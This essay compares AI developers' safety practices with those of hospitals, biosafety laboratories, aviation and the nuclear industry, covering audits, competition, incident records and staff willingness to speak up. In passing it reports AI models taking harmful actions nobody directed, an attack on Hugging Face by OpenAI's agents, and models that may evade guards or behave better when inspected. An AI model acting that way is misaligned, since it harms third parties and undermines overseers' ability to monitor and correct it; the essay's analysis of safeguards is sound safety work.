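For their most serious risks, AI developers have few rules as clearly worth following as the surgical checklist's instruction to confirm that staff have the right patient. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has called for an international body to help set protocols for new models. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in September 2026 that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until there were widely recognised safety standards. Until such standards exist, a course may teach a practice that doesn't work, and an auditor may certify that everyone follows it. This makes it harder for AI developers to repeat the better results found for checklists and certificates elsewhere.

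Biology laboratories have had decades to settle their rules and still disagree. For diagnostic work on Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, Germany and Italy recommend BSL-4 laboratories, the United States allows BSL-3, and Bulgaria and Turkey recommend BSL-2, according to Garbuglia and colleagues. *Biosafety Level-4 Laboratories in Europe* says that authorities don't always base rules on documented evidence of effectiveness. One example is a rule that at least two people must be in the laboratory at all times, which some BSL-4 scientists strongly oppose. AI developers should test a rule before they train thousands of people to follow it, though they shouldn't wait for complete agreement.

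Even a good rule can quickly become outdated because AI models improve so fast. OpenAI's agents completed 13% of research tasks of four to eight hours without help in March 2026 and 35% in October. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models went from a success rate of about 20% on a test of reproducing published research to saturating it in fifteen months. A factory's machines rarely change this much between a certifier's visits. A yearly audit, such as the one Illinois will require, could therefore approve safeguards for a model that the developer has already replaced. Evaluators who stay inside the company, as METR does at Anthropic, avoid much of this problem.

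### Attackers and rivals

People who want to misuse a model look for whatever its safeguards miss, whereas a workplace hazard such as a slippery floor doesn't adapt to safety measures. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic estimates 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were violating its terms of service. On revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months, that would be roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, which shows that breaking the rules can be a large business. Many of these customers may be rival labs copying Claude's answers rather than people planning attacks.

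Anthropic also says in its roadmap that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". Results from the seat belt and workplace studies are therefore too optimistic to apply to misuse. The phishing trial, which simulated an attacker, is more relevant, and its results were poor.

Competition makes it harder for AI developers to be cautious. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by racing, whatever the others do, although all of them might prefer that everyone slowed down. Two people told The New York Times, in an article republished by The Irish Times, that companies also feared antitrust trouble if they agreed among themselves to pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that Anthropic won't slow down alone and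 expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate its own research.

AI developers compete much more than the companies that worked with INPO, the nuclear industry's safety organisation. INPO's apparent success is therefore less likely to recur among AI developers, while the shirking that may have undermined Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety programme, is more likely. Developers may still increase their safety work despite competition. OpenAI says that the recorded working time its researchers spend on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September 2026, with faster growth after the Hugging Face attack. This figure measures effort rather than any reduction in risk, but researchers' time is expensive.

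### One fault and one repair for everyone

Hospitals make their mistakes separately. Suppose 100 hospitals each have a 1% chance a year of adopting a faulty procedure that harms 1,000 patients. In 63% of years, at least one hospital will adopt the procedure, and the others can learn from it. If one AI developer served all the same people and had the same 1% chance of a fault, the expected harm would still be 1,000 people a year. But 100,000 people would be harmed at once, on average once a century, and the developer's record would look perfect in the years between.

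OpenAI may have had a fault of this kind in 2025. Its own figures suggest that the August version of GPT-5 responded to suicidal users worse than the model it replaced. A developer's clean record is therefore even weaker evidence than a clean record across many hospitals, and it is harder to learn from other people's small failures.

The October repair also reached everyone who used the default model. Ontario's hospitals had to persuade thousands of people to complete a checklist at every operation, and many probably just ticked the boxes. A software update doesn't need each employee's cooperation, so a developer has a better chance than a hospital of getting a proven safeguard to nearly all its users, though it can't update copies of a model that other people have downloaded. A bad repair spreads just as quickly, so a developer should start with a small share of users. In the example above,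 starting with 1% of people would limit the harm to 1,000, if someone noticed the fault at that stage.

### Records and repeated tests

When Ritterson and Casagrande wrote in 2017, the United States had no standard system for tracking accidents or near misses in high-containment laboratories. Laboratories feared that sharing their records would bring bad publicity, and many accidents leave no trace unless someone writes them down. At an AI developer, almost all the work happens on computers that can record it automatically, and Anthropic aims to have central, searchable records by January 2027.

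This makes near misses a more promising source of evidence at AI developers than in a laboratory. A developer can also go back and look for a problem it didn't know about at the time, as Anthropic did with its cyber tests. But the deadline shows that the records are still incomplete, and outsiders can't search them as King and Lenox searched factories' emissions reports.

Developers can also test a safeguard far more often than a hospital can rehearse an emergency. If a classifier catches all of 10,000 planted requests, its miss rate for similar requests is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence (by the rule of three). Such frequent testing should make developers better than most employers at finding and repairing specific weaknesses.

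However, a test can be repeated and still be a poor one. Business Standard reports that Anthropic increasingly uses Claude to write and review code and to automate evaluations and safety audits. A model that audits its own code may overlook a fault it also missed when writing the code.

### Staff who already know the danger

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government, in an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The letter had 1,224 signatories a day after publication (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*), including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Fortune, 2026).

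Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, wrote that he saw a greater than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. Former and current employees have set up the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments.

A course that tells staff at AI developers that AI could be dangerous would waste their time. They have less to learn than the workers in most training studies, but they may be more willing to report a problem, which training often fails to achieve. Every full-time employee at Anthropic can also read the unredacted version of its safety roadmap, so thousands of people could notice if a goal redacted from the public version were removed. On balance, these differences make commitments more likely to succeed, if employees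 can speak up without losing their jobs.

Some employees doubt that they can speak openly. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) counts 267 anonymous names out of 1,134, or 24%, in an early copy of the list of signatories. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in autumn 2026 warned of a chilling effect on their former colleagues. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes an internal memo in which OpenAI said, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". Even if that is true, employees who can't check it may decide to keep quiet.

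AI researchers' scarce skills give them more leverage than most factory workers have. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that a company would rather negotiate with a dozen leading researchers than lose them, and that workers at rival companies could coordinate with less antitrust scrutiny than their employers would face. That leverage will shrink if AI agents take over the research. Employees' willingness to sign a letter also doesn't show that the staff on call would stop a test at four in the morning, because signing is a different act and the signatories are not a random sample of those staff.

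### Is AI too different to compare?

AI models can act on their own, and someone could reject all these comparisons for that reason. According to Mint, the first risk factor in Anthropic's filing warns that its models have taken "harmful actions that no user or third party directed". A factory machine doesn't search for a way around its guard or behave better when it detects an inspector. This difference is a good reason to distrust any forecast that multiplies a factory's results by a developer's numbers.

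The organisations around the hazard behave in much more familiar ways. In 2014 people found old vials of smallpox virus in an unsecured storeroom on a US government research campus. The rules for handling smallpox could not protect anyone from vials that nobody had listed, much as Anthropic's classifiers could not help on platforms that its risk assessment had overlooked. That year a laboratory at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also sent out a harmless flu strain contaminated with dangerous H5N1. The laboratory that received it discovered the mistake, just as Hugging Face discovered the attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did.

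Companies in other industries have also failed to pass on warnings. Ritterson and Casagrande describe the crash of TWA flight 514 near Washington in 1974, which killed 92 people. Weeks earlier, a United Airlines flight had narrowly avoided an accident with the same cause. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the rest of the industry. American aviation then introduced a no-fault reporting system, and accident rates have since fallen to about a third of their level in the early 1970s. Better aircraft and navigation surely account for part of the decline.

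Auditing of laboratories is also weak in several European countries. Few laboratories there use ISO 35001, some of the countries have no accredited body that could audit them against it, and a laboratory generally doesn't need the certificate to operate.

These parallels also have a weakness, because large organisations receive so many warnings that investigators can find an ignored one after almost any accident. To know how dangerous ignoring warnings is, we would also need to count the times people ignored one and nothing happened.

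Ritterson and Casagrande used error rates from other industries to estimate which laboratory activities were riskier than others, but they could not estimate the absolute chance of an accident. Their work suggests that AI developers can use evidence from other industries to learn where safeguards tend to fail, but should not expect benefits of the same size.

| Finding from other employers | How well it transfers | Main reason |
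|---|---|---|
| A report of completion says little about harm | Well | Documents are as easy to finish at a developer as elsewhere |
| Equipment is more reliable than instructions | Well | A physical barrier limits agents as well as people |
| Short phishing lessons do little | Well | Attackers can send a developer's staff the same emails |
| Alarms fail if nobody acts on them | Well | OpenAI's staff repeated the pattern in June 2026 |
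| Outside checks improve self-regulation | Partly | Models change between visits, and developers limit access |
| Team practice improves the response to danger | Partly | People still make key decisions, but agents do more of the work |
| Certificates reduce injuries by up to a fifth | Hardly | The studies counted injuries to employees, under more settled rules |
| INPO probably made nuclear plants safer | Hardly | Developers compete harder and have no comparable regulator |

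The findings on outside checks and team practice are the most worth testing at an AI developer, because the differences from the employers studied could make these measures either more or less effective. An evaluator with permanent access to complete records might achieve more than any factory inspector, but one who visits once a year might achieve less.
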